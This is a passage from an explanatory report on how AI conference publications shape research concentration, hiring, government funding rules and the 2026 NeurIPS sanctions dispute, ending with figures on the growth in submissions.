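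Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treated the success of deep learning in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a sudden change that affected ten AI conferences but not the other 47. They used those 47 to predict how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences without deep learning, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers. They grouped universities by their position in the QS World University Rankings, which aren't specific to computer science.

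| Group | Average papers per conference per year (all 57) | Estimated change at each AI conference per year |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 23 | +45 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | 67 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −8 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 |

The gains at the top are much larger than the losses lower down, because the conferences grew. Most lower-ranked universities didn't disappear from AI, but they missed out on the growth. (Ahmed and Wahed give a loss of 14 papers for universities ranked 201–300 in their introduction and 8 in their results, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

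Partnerships with companies account for much of the difference. The number of papers that companies co-wrote with top-50 universities rose by 26 per conference per year, while the number co-wrote with universities ranked 301–500 rose by 4. A university with good company partners can use computers and data that it couldn't otherwise afford. Companies get to work with researchers who know the methods, and they have more reason to look for them at universities that are already strong.

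Ahmed and Wahed's study shows that deep learning widened the gap, but not that computing power was the only reason. Deep learning also raised salaries and changed which skills mattered, and leading universities may have had more people with those skills. Another weakness is that the study grouped universities by their 2018 QS ranking, and some may have reached the top 50 by then partly because they had done well in AI.

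The data end in 2019, before the rise of large language models and the recent success of Chinese universities. Training the largest models now costs far more than most universities can pay, so the gap between companies and universities has probably grown in that kind of research. Research on theory and evaluation can still be done with much less computing power. CSRankings leaves companies out, so it can't show whether their share of papers has changed since 2019.

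More recent data on concentration cover seven ACM conferences from 2010 to 2024, including KDD but none of the five main AI conferences. In *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix*, Chelikavada and Bennett (2025) found that a small number of authors published far more often than others at these conferences. This inequality was greater in five countries with high research spending (the United States, China, Japan, Germany and South Korea) than in five others. They suspect that governments in some countries push researchers to publish too much.

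The comparison between countries is unreliable because Chelikavada and Bennett identified authors only by first and last name. Many people in China and South Korea share names, so the method can count several researchers as one who seems extremely productive. This would exaggerate inequality in the countries where Chelikavada and Bennett suspect bad incentives.

### What a different formula could change

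CSRankings could correct the biases its own rules create by showing credits per professor beside the total, using a worldwide threshold for new areas, and counting the leading journals. Readers could then use the total to find a department with many possible advisers, and the per-professor figure to compare professors' productivity.

Any ranking that counts accepted papers, including CSRankings, reproduces the biases in publishing. No formula can correct for papers that researchers never wrote because they lacked computers, or that area chairs rejected because they didn't recognise the authors. Counting papers per person wouldn't remove these biases either, since a professor with more computing power can publish more. Reducing them would take changes outside the rankings, such as the publicly funded research cloud that Ahmed and Wahed support, which would give universities access to computers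 they can't afford to buy.

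## How publication venue affects hiring, promotion and pay

An acceptance at ICLR raises a student's or postdoc's chance of working for a large technology company three years later by about nine percentage points, according to the best study. Universities also look at where candidates have published, but the effect on academic careers is harder to measure because candidates with papers at leading conferences often also come from a famous university and have a well-connected adviser. In 2026, after AI had made papers much easier to produce, groups of theorists and mathematicians asked hiring committees to rely less on publication lists and to find out what candidates understand.

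### Where employers see the name of a conference

Conference organisers know that employers rely on their decisions. When ICLR's chairs explained their submission rules for 2027, they listed four purposes of peer review, including helping institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. They wrote that the true impact of research often becomes clear only years later. Institutions have to decide sooner, and publication gives them an "intermediate quality signal".

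Venue may matter least in doctoral admissions. *I don't care about majors, minors, or honors programs. Do you?* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity by a member of admissions committees, lists what its author considers: an applicant's courses, letters, personal statement, and any papers, "whether or not they have been published". Other committees may give publication more weight, especially in machine learning, where many applicants already have published papers.

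Companies consider publications when they hire researchers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) notes that advertisements for research scientists often list publications as a preferred qualification. Companies also hire doctoral students as research interns. These students usually have only a few papers, so one acceptance can make up much of their record.

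*The Academic Job Search*, one candidate's account, describes the application for a professorship as mainly essays and reference letters. Conference names appear on the CV, where a committee member can read them without opening a paper. Many rejections have nothing to do with the CV. A department may want someone in a single area, several areas may be competing for one post, or the professors may already prefer another candidate.

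Some committee members also look up the conferences in a tier list. Huiberts recalls in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee had "some laggard still counting papers and looking at CORE rankings", and that they fell silent when someone reminded them that their institution had signed DORA, a declaration against judging researchers by the journals they publish in.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) has long advised tenure committees to look beyond the number of publications. Its 2015 memo *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, by Batya Friedman and Fred Schneider, recommended judging candidates for a first post on their best one or two publications, and candidates for tenure on their best three to five. Universities don't have to follow this advice. A tenure committee usually includes people from other disciplines, who can't judge a machine learning paper themselves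 and so rely on outside letters and the venue's reputation.

### What an acceptance is worth in industry

Miserocchi and colleagues matched about 150,000 computer science authors to their online professional profiles. The papers came from 89 conferences used by CSRankings, 24 of them in AI. The researchers defined top firms as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. Among people who finished a doctorate in 2005, about 5% worked at one of these firms three years later and 26% had a tenure-track post. For those who finished in 2020, the shares were 11% and 15%.

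The table shows how the chance of each kind of first job changed with every extra paper an author had published before graduating. It covers people with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees.

| First job | Share of all graduates | Change per AI paper (percentage points) | Change per other computer science paper (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top firm | 7.7% | +0.53 | −0.10 |
| Research scientist | 7.7% | +0.79 | −0.29 |
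| Engineer | 27.0% | −0.65 | +0.04 |
| Postdoc | 11.2% | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Tenure-track post | 7.9% | −0.01 | +0.22 |

AI papers were associated with better job prospects at the top firms but had no visible link to the chance of getting a tenure-track post. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs. This doesn't show that universities undervalue AI papers, because students who want to work at Google may choose to write AI papers, and those who have written the most may turn down professorships for better pay.

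Miserocchi and colleagues used ICLR's public reviews to estimate the effect of acceptance itself. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, excluding those who already worked at a top firm, and compared how much the share working at top firms rose among accepted and rejected authors. In the simplest version of this comparison, the share rose 2.4 percentage points more among accepted authors, an increase 54% larger than that among rejected authors.

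Accepted authors had better papers and stronger CVs to begin with, so the researchers gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled them. A rejected author whose estimated chance of acceptance was *p* received a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 4 for an 80% chance and 0.25 for a 20% chance. In the preferred version, the weights also make the two groups' averages equal on many characteristics, including the most common score their papers received, their age, and their earlier jobs and publications.

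With these weights, an acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, rising from 4.3 points after one year to 9.4 after three. It was about 2 points for people already employed in academia.

Better controls nearly doubled the estimate, although they usually shrink estimates of this kind. One reason is that the weights shift the comparison from rejected authors in industry towards rejected students. The weights also make the result depend heavily on a fairly small number of people who were rejected despite high scores. A separate check, which paired 1,263 accepted authors with similar rejected ones, gave noisier estimates of about the same size.

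Some of the effect may still come from better papers. After weighting, accepted papers scored 0.38 points higher on average than rejected ones, and area chairs may have noticed strengths that the scores did not reflect. But many rejected authors soon published the same paper at another leading conference, so the comparison understates the gap between having such a paper and never having one.

Recruiting at the conference explains part of the effect. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, and sponsors get a booth and often hold recruiting events. Students and postdocs with accepted papers were about one percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. Miserocchi and colleagues found no such increase for companies that had sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after, which suggests that meeting recruiters mattered. The top firms sponsor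 ICLR almost every year, so the same test can't separate the effect of meeting their recruiters from the effect of having an ICLR paper on a CV.

The jobs data end in 2023, and the six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The data treat a student's university as the main affiliation, so internships don't count as moves. Newer laboratories may value papers less, since some publish little. Even at the six firms, a paper seems to matter more for getting hired than for staying, since employees who published an AI paper were no more likely to remain the following year. Researchers who moved to a top firm saw their yearly output fall by about 57% after five years, relative to people who moved to tenure-track posts.

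Evidence on pay is mostly indirect. Miserocchi and colleagues tracked employers, not salaries, but industry research jobs pay more on average than academic ones, so an acceptance that leads to an industry job will usually raise a person's income. Keselman's regression relates professors' salaries to the venues where they publish, but it can't show that the papers affected their pay.

The benefit also differed between men and women. Among 2,354 male students and postdocs, an acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm three years later by 9.4 percentage points but didn't help them get tenure-track posts. Among 728 women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 percentage points after one to two years but had no lasting effect on the chance of working at a top firm. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest this is because universities were trying to hire more women. If the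 pattern is real, the same achievement leads to lower-paid jobs for women than for men, although the estimates for women come from a small group and vary a lot from year to year.

### The hierarchy of faculty hiring

Professors come disproportionately from a minority of universities. *Systematic Inequality and Hierarchy in Faculty Hiring Networks* (Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore, 2015) recorded where nearly 19,000 North American professors of computer science, business and history had earned their doctorates. A quarter of the universities had trained between 71% and 86% of them, depending on the field. Only 9% to 14% worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them.

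Clauset and colleagues measured universities' prestige from hiring data, ranking them so that as few people as possible moved to a higher-ranked one. The resulting hierarchy was steeper than the one this method finds in random data.

American universities as a whole also hire many of their professors from a small group of universities. *Quantifying Hierarchy and Dynamics in US Faculty Hiring and Retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covered all tenure-track professors at 368 universities between 2011 and 2020. About a fifth of the universities had trained 80% of those with American doctorates, and five had trained more than one in eight.

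Neither study can show whether committees choose candidates for their university's name or for their own merits. Leading departments admit stronger students, give them better-known advisers and more computing power, and award more doctorates. Their students may publish more at NeurIPS for all of these reasons, and a committee that looked only at publications would then hire many of the same people as one that looked only at the university's name.

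In the table of first jobs, Miserocchi and colleagues compared graduates of the same institution, so the university's name can't explain why those with more AI papers joined top firms more often. Differences in talent could explain it, and so could the adviser, since a famous one improves a student's papers and also knows people at Google.

The ICLR comparison controls best for paper quality, because it compares papers with similar scores. It also removes the effect of any advantage that stays constant over a person's career, but not of an adviser's help, which matters most in the year a student looks for a job. The ideal test would compare two students of the same adviser with equally good papers, one accepted and one rejected. Nobody seems to have done this for academic posts.

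There is good evidence that acceptance at a leading AI conference helps people get jobs at large companies, but much less evidence that it helps them get professorships. It probably helps in academia too, given how committee members describe their own habits, though it may mostly decide between candidates who are already in contention because of their universities and recommendation letters.

### Luck with two or three papers

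The two-committee experiments showed that acceptance depends partly on luck, which matters much more to a student than to a large research group. Suppose a student has three good papers, each with an even chance of acceptance. The student has a one in eight chance of three rejections and the same chance of three acceptances. Two students with equally good papers will have different numbers of acceptances 69% of the time.

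A group that submits 40 such papers can expect 20 acceptances, and about 96% of the time it will have between 14 and 26. Luck with reviewers therefore makes little difference to its leader's CV. Students in the group who co-author several papers are also protected a little, but a student working alone with an adviser is not.

Rejections don't appear on a CV, so someone who submits 30 papers and gets a fifth of them accepted can list six, while a student who submits three with a 50% success rate can list one or two. At ICLR 2026, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers, and the chairs report that many of these authors had acceptance rates well below average.

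A second attempt cuts the chance of having nothing accepted from one in eight to one in 64, but a student looking for a job may not have time for one. *The Academic Job Search* gives the usual deadline for faculty applications as late November to mid-December, and ICLR will announce its 2027 decisions on 16 December. A paper that NeurIPS rejected in September will usually still be under review at ICLR when its author applies. Kim and colleagues point out that reviewers face no consequences when a bad decision harms an author.

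### Screening by venue or reading the work

A search committee can't read everything candidates send, but it can look over a candidate's list of venues in a minute. Crystal Lee calculates that if 1,000 candidates each send three one-page letters, the letters come to 3,000 pages. Three papers from each candidate would add 3,000 papers. At an hour a paper, a committee of six would need about 500 hours per member to read them.

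Lee prefers searches that first ask only for a cover letter, a CV and a research statement, then request recommendation letters and writing samples from candidates who reach the second round. This saves everyone work, but it means the CV counts most at the stage where most candidates are eliminated.

Venue names are also fairer than some of the alternatives. Conference reviewers have no stake in whether a particular student gets a job, and favouritism towards famous institutions at ICLR seems to be small. Recommendation letters depend far more on whom a candidate knows. Fortnow (2026) writes in *How Will We Judge?* that letter writers in computer science are as positive as they can be without lying, so readers have to infer the real opinion. AI now seems to write some letters, which makes this harder.

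The Scientist's *Using Data to Hire High-Impact Faculty* argues more broadly for using numbers in hiring. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that statistical analysis is at least as good a way to judge people as intuition after an informal interview. The data it suggests include the number of a candidate's papers, the impact factors of the journals, the ranking of the candidate's college and the h-index of the candidate's mentor. The last two would remove much of the fairness gained by using data, because a student from an unknown university can get a paper into NeurIPS but can't change the university's ranking or the mentor's h-index.

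Screening candidates by venue harms research. Fortnow has seen students and young professors write many more papers as the field came to rely on numbers, often with just enough in each to get it accepted. Reading candidates' papers is a better guard against this, because anyone who reads a thin paper can see that there is little in it. Reading also shows things that a conference's name doesn't, such as whether the candidate asks good questions.

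A sensible compromise is to let a strong venue count in a candidate's favour at the first stage, without letting its absence count against anyone whose research statement looks promising. The committee can then read the shortlisted candidates' papers, after which the venue adds very little information. This works only if committee members do the reading. When Fortnow chaired a department, it required faculty applicants to upload just one paper, and Fortnow isn't sure that someone always read it.

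### Proposals from 2026

By 2026 AI could write publishable mathematics, and a long list of papers no longer showed that its author had done a lot of work. A group of theory faculty issued a short statement on hiring, which Fortnow reproduces and supports, in response to a report by a working group at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science. The statement says committees should consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, in addition to any number of earlier ones. They should also test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand these works, for example in a "chalk talk", where the candidate explains the mathematics at a board.

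The limit removes the reward for publishing more than three recent papers, but a committee can still prefer three papers at famous conferences to three published elsewhere. If nobody on the committee reads the papers, the venue could matter more than it does now. Someone who published a lot before July 2026 can still list all of those papers, while a student who started later can list only three works. That advantage will fade as the older papers age.

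Testing understanding is the stronger of the two recommendations. Theory papers list their authors alphabetically, so committees have never been able to tell from the author list who did what. Authors now often disclose how they used AI, but Fortnow expects them to word these statements carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once jobs depend on them. Candidates who have to answer questions at a board can't hide a poor understanding of the work as easily. But departments can test only the few people they interview, so this doesn't change how they choose whom to interview. Fortnow raises the possibility of using AI to read all the applications and conduct first interviews, but suspects that departments would be uneasy about it.

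Huiberts argues that in much of Europe, applicants already attach three papers for the committee to read, and the committee uses the full publication list only to check that they have enough experience. A new paper then helps a researcher only if it is better than their third-best, so they have no reason to rush out weak ones. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has found stable employment.

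Mathematicians have given similar advice. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want committees to rely more on talks and discussion and to stop treating papers alone as decisive. In their blog summary, they add that a theorem proved with heavy help from AI should count as much as one proved without it, because the committee's job is to assess the mathematician.

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians who met in October, recommends that departments give less credit for being first to prove a result, particularly if AI could have produced the argument with little work. It recommends more credit for clear exposition, new questions, and proofs that a computer can check. It also suggests that applicants might send explanatory videos and that departments might accept research statements that omit future plans. The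 report acknowledges that these changes may mean more work for faculty, at least for a while.

Judging candidates through conversation also introduces biases. Etingof and Gerovitch want letters to come from people who know the candidate well. This favors students at leading departments, who meet more of the people whose letters are influential. Confident speakers may also do better than their mathematics deserves. Committees can reduce this second bias by asking every candidate the same questions and having members score the answers separately before they meet, as Lee has done on hiring committees in industry.

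These proposals arrived in a difficult job market. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) reports that rich universities and the main state universities are still hiring, but many others have cut back or stopped. It predicts that the strongest theory students will find good jobs and those just below them will struggle. One more acceptance could matter most to the second group.

Applicants also can't tell which rules a committee will use. Every committee Huiberts has served on asked applicants for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did. A student who writes three excellent papers may still meet a committee that counts publications. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, an appeal to mathematicians, doctoral student Harlev (2026) asks each department to state in this year's job advertisements which kinds of work it will reward,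 without waiting for the whole field to agree.

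## How governments and funders use venue rankings

Governments and funders often put in writing which publications they reward, as Harlev asks departments to do. A conference's grade can then bring money to a researcher or a university. The rules differ widely between countries. Chinese universities use the CCF list, Hungary is only starting to count conference papers, and Australia and Brazil graded venues for national assessments before moving away from the practice. In March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, withdrew travel money and recognition from NeurIPS over a rule on sanctioned institutions. CAST had not changed its position three weeks after NeurIPS corrected the rule.

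### From a grade to money

The simplest rules set a minimum publication requirement. For example, *Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctoral students at Technion in Israel need a first-author paper at an A* conference before they can defend their thesis. A funder can set a similar condition for a fellowship.

Other rules convert grades into points. Finland's education ministry bases part of its university funding on publications. Under the weights it introduced in 2021, a peer-reviewed article at level 2 of the national list counted three times as much as one at level 1, and an article at level 3 four times as much. With those weights, moving ICLR from level 1 to level 3 would quadruple what a Finnish university earns from an ICLR paper. Universities compete for a fixed sum, so the extra money would come out of the funding for other publications.

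Tapolcai and colleagues report that several Chinese universities also directly fund work that appears at A* and A conferences, using their own lists, which differ little from CORE's. They add that Chinese researchers have since become much more visible at those conferences, but not at B and C ones. This pattern is consistent with the funding having an effect, but China was also training far more AI researchers over the same period, and the study doesn't compare universities that paid with universities that didn't.

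Authors have to pay to present an accepted paper at a conference. Many universities and funders already cover the fees that journals charge to make an article free to read. Tapolcai and colleagues want Hungary to support conference papers too, and to pay at least the registration and travel costs of young researchers.

Applicants can look up all of these rules, but not a grant reviewer's opinion of their publication list. In Hungary, conference papers have played a significant role in two competitive grant schemes, Lendület and the computer science panel of OTKA, even though the country's evaluation system mostly counts journal articles. Reviewers who know the field can therefore make up for a bad rule, but they can also favour famous venues when no rule requires it.

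None of this shows that having a paper accepted helps a researcher win a grant. Keselman's regression linked venues to awards from the US National Science Foundation, but researchers with good ideas are likely both to get papers accepted and to win grants. The ICLR study by Miserocchi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of acceptance, but it tracked authors' jobs, not their grants. A funder could use the same method to study its own applicants.

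### Hungary's preference for journals

Hungarian computer scientists have to choose early whether to focus on journals or conferences, because a doctorate and later grants at home depend mainly on journal articles, while an international career depends on papers at leading conferences. Tapolcai and colleagues found only three doctoral schools whose regulations explicitly recognise high-quality conference papers. They note that the researcher listed fourth on one of this century's most influential papers would barely meet Hungary's minimum requirements for a PhD, because most of that person's work appeared at conferences.

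The rules began to change in 2026. The funding contract of HUN-REN, the national network of research institutes, now includes A* and A papers among its indicators, and so do the performance targets of some universities. Tapolcai and colleagues propose that evaluators go further and automatically treat an A* paper as equal to an article in the top tenth of journals, and an A paper as equal to one in the rest of the top quarter.

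They base these equivalences on scarcity. They estimate that, of 3.4 million conference papers published since 2000, 6% appeared at A* conferences and 11% at A conferences. The corresponding journal classes contain 10% and 15% of journals. On these figures, an A* paper is at least as rare as an article in a top-10% journal. However, the conference figures are shares of papers, while the journal figures are shares of journals, which vary greatly in size. Rarity is also weak evidence of quality unless the average conference paper is about as good as the average journal article.

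The study converted each person's conference papers into "A* equivalents" to see where successful researchers end up. An A paper counts as a third of an A* paper, because about three times as many papers reach at least A as reach A*. B papers count as a sixth, C papers as a ninth, and papers at unlisted conferences as a fifteenth. The table combines the study's figures for theoretical and applied researchers.

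| A* equivalents | Researchers | Still in Hungarian research | In Hungarian industry | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 56 | 12 | 1 | 43 |
| 6 to 12 | 58 | 23 | 4 | 31 |
| 3 to 6 | 100 | 55 | 12 | 33 |
| 1 to 3 | 228 | 136 | 43 | 49 |

About three-quarters of the people in the most successful group work abroad, compared with about a fifth of those in the least successful. Tapolcai and colleagues blame this partly on the evaluation system, but it may not be the main cause. Foreign universities and companies often pay better. The count also includes papers that people wrote after they left, and moving to a large AI group abroad probably helps someone publish more at A* conferences.

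The comparison between theoretical and applied researchers doesn't settle the question either. The study suggests that Hungary keeps more of its theorists because its evaluation system has had longer to adapt to their conferences. Among people with 6 to 12 equivalents, 15 of 22 theorists stayed in Hungarian research, compared with 8 of 36 applied researchers. But in the group below that range, 55% of theorists and 55% of applied researchers stayed, and in the group above it, theorists were slightly less likely to stay.

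There is better evidence for the complaint about wasted effort, though how much is wasted is uncertain. Some researchers rewrite accepted conference papers for journals purely to get credit at home, which Tapolcai and colleagues call a form of "double bookkeeping". They found a journal version with the same title for about 23% of papers at A* and A conferences. That figure leaves out versions with new titles, but it includes some that researchers would have written anyway to add proofs or experiments.

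### China's lists and its campaign against counting papers

Chinese universities use CCF's classes in their own lists. Peking University's recommended venues for AI include everything in CCF's classes A and B, plus others such as *Cognitive Psychology*. A computing department at China University of Petroleum (2025) posts submission deadlines sorted by CCF class. Some universities also grade conferences themselves. In 2021, Tongji University published a list for graduate students that sorts conferences in every discipline, including architecture, into top, A and B grades.

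China's government has tried to stop universities and funders from simply counting papers. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop rewarding staff and departments directly for articles in the Science Citation Index, a commercial database of journals. The science ministry also told evaluators of basic research to look at representative works, normally no more than five, and wanted at least a third of them to come from Chinese journals.

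This policy restricted the counting of papers but kept venue prestige as a sign of quality. The science ministry named three kinds of high-quality paper, including papers presented at top conferences in China or abroad, and let each institution's academic committee decide which conferences qualified. For AI, a committee can use the conferences that CCF already ranks as class A.

CCF's downgrade of IJCAI is a rough test of how much authors care about these classes. CCF classes directly affect promotion and performance reviews at Chinese universities, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026), a report on the meeting by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Yet authors in China sent more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI 2026, over 60% of all submissions. Leiphone concludes that people may overestimate CCF's influence, but the submission figures aren't enough to establish this, because the article doesn't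 say how many papers came from China in earlier years or whether authors knew about the downgrade before the deadline.

Rules that depend on an outside list can also fail if the list disappears. Yu writes that many universities and funders had built the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal ranking into their formal rules, and had no standard to follow when the academy stopped updating it in March 2026. Yu works for the company behind a proposed replacement and so has a reason to stress the problem, but any institution that names a single list in its rules runs this risk.

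### What Australia and Brazil tried

Australia used graded venues in its first national research assessment, Excellence in Research for Australia, in 2010. The Australian Research Council published ranked lists of journals and, for computing and some other fields, conferences. It could draw on CORE's earlier work for the conference rankings. In 2011 the research minister, Kim Carr, dropped the ranks after university managers had begun to set staff targets for publishing in A and A* journals. The government had meant the grades to help expert panels judge whole disciplines.

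In Brazil, the federal agency CAPES evaluates graduate programmes and has used a scale called Qualis to grade the venues where their staff and students publish. Its computing committee graded conferences as well as journals. A programme with a very low evaluation can lose its recognition, and the best ones get extra funding. For the period from 2025 to 2028, CAPES decided to classify individual articles instead of giving each one its journal's grade, though committees can still use a journal's citation figures when they classify an article.

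If a country switched to a different list, the grades of the leading conferences would change little. Tapolcai and colleagues cite a comparison which found that CORE, CCF and the Brazilian and Australian lists largely agree on the top conferences. How a country uses the grades matters more. A panel can use an A to help it judge work it is already reading, or a manager can set an A as a target for each member of staff.

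### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026 two Chinese bodies used their control over funding and conference grades to pressure NeurIPS. The conference's handbook, published on 23 March, said the NeurIPS Foundation couldn't provide services to people representing sanctioned institutions. Caixin Global reports that these services included peer review and publication. The handbook linked to a US government search tool that covers many kinds of restriction. American agencies have sanctioned companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and universities such as Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

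When CCF called for a boycott on 25 March, it also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers didn't promptly correct the rule. Two days later, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It would spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on international ones that respected Chinese scholars' rights. It also barred applicants for its own projects from listing NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements.

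NeurIPS reversed the rule later that day. Baptista, who covered the dispute for Reuters, reports that the reversal came soon after CAST's announcement. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but NeurIPS (2026) said that the broad link was an error caused by miscommunication with its lawyers, and that it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. Objections from researchers outside China may also have contributed. The Transmitter reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review for the conference the day before the reversal.

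The corrected rule covers far fewer institutions. According to NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, the conference can't accept papers from anyone on the US government's list of Specially Designated Nationals, or from anyone who represents or is affiliated with someone on it. It will consider papers from institutions that face only other kinds of sanctions.

CCF doesn't seem to have carried out its conditional threat. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* still lists NeurIPS in class A, alongside its May 2026 deadline. In April, The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that CAST, which had set no such condition, was still refusing to recognise the papers.

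CAST's written rule applied only to one year's conference and to CAST's own money, and CAST said it would still recognise a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated it fairly. But the rule's effect may have been much wider. An anonymous Chinese scientist who had been an area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. This is one person's impression.

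The dispute was not about the quality of NeurIPS papers. Under CAST's rule, a grant reviewer would have had to ignore a 2026 NeurIPS paper but could have counted an equally good one from 2025. CAST had reason to defend researchers whom NeurIPS's original rule would have shut out. But by keeping its measures in place after the correction, CAST penalized Chinese authors, who had no say in what NeurIPS wrote.

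### Conference papers as a measure of national strength

Policymakers also look at conference papers to judge which country leads in AI. According to AI World, a website that follows the industry, China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. Such comparisons depend on how the analyst counts papers with authors in both countries. These joint papers are becoming less common. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney examined 1.4 million publications and found that cooperation in AI between the two countries peaked in 2019.

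MacroPolo, a think tank founded by the Paulson Institute in Chicago, became known for a tracker that counts people instead of papers. MacroPolo's *AI Research Talent Data* identifies top researchers mainly by whether they have published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. It then records where they earned their first degree and doctorate and where they work. Someone who graduated from Peking University, took a doctorate at Stanford and now works at Google in California counts as talent that China produced and the United States employs, whereas a count of papers by country would not show that the researcher's first degree was from China.

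With more than 15,000 researchers in the data, luck in peer review largely cancels out between countries, but systematic gaps remain. MacroPolo acknowledges that the tracker leaves out people in companies that don't publish their work and specialists in robotics and language processing who publish elsewhere. If American laboratories become more secretive than Chinese ones, the United States will appear to lose talent even if nobody moves. A first degree is also only a rough guide to where someone comes from, and the affiliation on a paper may be out of date.

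The page describes all three conferences as accepting less than 25% of submissions, but ICML and ICLR both accepted about 27% in 2026, so the filter is slightly looser than it appears. A greater problem is that governments can change the numbers without changing the researchers or their work. If Chinese authors avoided NeurIPS 2026 because of CAST's decision, a tracker that relied on that meeting would count fewer top researchers in China.

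### Reading the work instead

Reformers want funders to stop judging papers by their venue. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted in 2012, asks funders to tell applicants that a paper's scientific content matters much more than which journal published it. The declaration focuses on journal impact factors, but the same reasoning applies to conferences. Since acceptance depends partly on luck, a funder who reads the paper can learn a lot that the acceptance doesn't show.

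The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a 2022 European agreement. Its members commit to relying mainly on expert judgement, with peer review at the centre, and to no longer using journal- and publication-based metrics inappropriately. They can still use numbers to support that judgement. A panel could therefore consider a conference's grade without breaking the agreement, but a formula that awards points for each A* paper would be hard to defend.

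For a small funder, the main practical obstacle to having experts read applicants' papers is finding independent reviewers. In a research community as small as Hungary's, many of the people who understand an application will have worked with the applicant or will be competing for the same money. Foreign reviewers can help, but the funder has to find and perhaps pay them. The reading time is more manageable. If a funder receives 200 applications with five papers each, and two people spend an hour on every paper, the reading takes 2,000 hours. Tapolcai and colleagues' data include 226 people still doing research in Hungary, so each would need about nine hours if all of them helped.

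Tapolcai and colleagues think Hungary is too small even to maintain its own list of conferences, so they recommend using CORE's. This saves money, but it also means adopting CORE's mistakes. Under their proposal, when ICORE lowered the theorem-proving conference ITP from A to B, Hungarian authors' papers there would have stopped counting automatically as equivalent to papers in a good journal, although no Hungarian expert had judged their work to be worse. A funder could limit the damage by letting applicants argue for papers at lower-graded conferences.

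## Why submissions keep growing, and what conferences have done about it

An acceptance at a leading conference can help a researcher get a job, and AI has made papers much easier to produce. Submissions have risen faster than the number of people qualified to review them. NeurIPS received 42% more papers in 2026 than in 2025, and by unofficial counts ICLR 2027 received nearly three times as many as ICLR 2026. Organisers have mostly responded by limiting how many papers an author may submit, but the limits are too high to block many papers.

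### How fast submissions are growing

NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to figures collected by Arbuzov and colleagues. AAAI received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 meeting. ICML 2026 received over 24,000, as Kim and colleagues report in their experiment on language models in reviewing. That was more than double the previous year's number, according to Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, which summarises an article in *Nature*. ICLR counted 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* gives a slightly higher total of 19,814, up 70% from 11,672 in 2025.

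Published submission counts often differ. Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* puts NeurIPS 2026 submissions at around 40,000. That count may include abstracts that authors registered without uploading a paper.

ICLR doesn't seem to have published an official total for 2027. Hiemstra (2026) reported 60,000 submissions in a social media post on 8 October, but the post includes a table from the researcher Denny Zhou that gives 55,972. Zhou pointed out that this is more than ICLR received in all previous years combined. It isn't clear whether either number includes abstracts without papers, or papers that ICLR later removed for breaking its new limits.

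Submissions to the preprint server arXiv are growing too. According to 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took eight years to double, then two years to nearly double again. Over those two years, submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold.

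### What is driving the growth

Until recently, the main cause was probably that more people were doing AI research. NeurIPS submissions rose more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers also average over 4.5 papers a year, twice as many as a decade earlier, according to a post on CSPaper, a forum about computer science conferences. If NeurIPS authors followed that trend, it would explain a doubling of submissions, but submissions rose about thirteenfold between 2014 and 2025. Most of the rest must have come from new authors, or from authors who used to publish elsewhere. The doubling in papers per researcher may itself partly reflect larger teams, because a paper with eight authors counts once for each of them.

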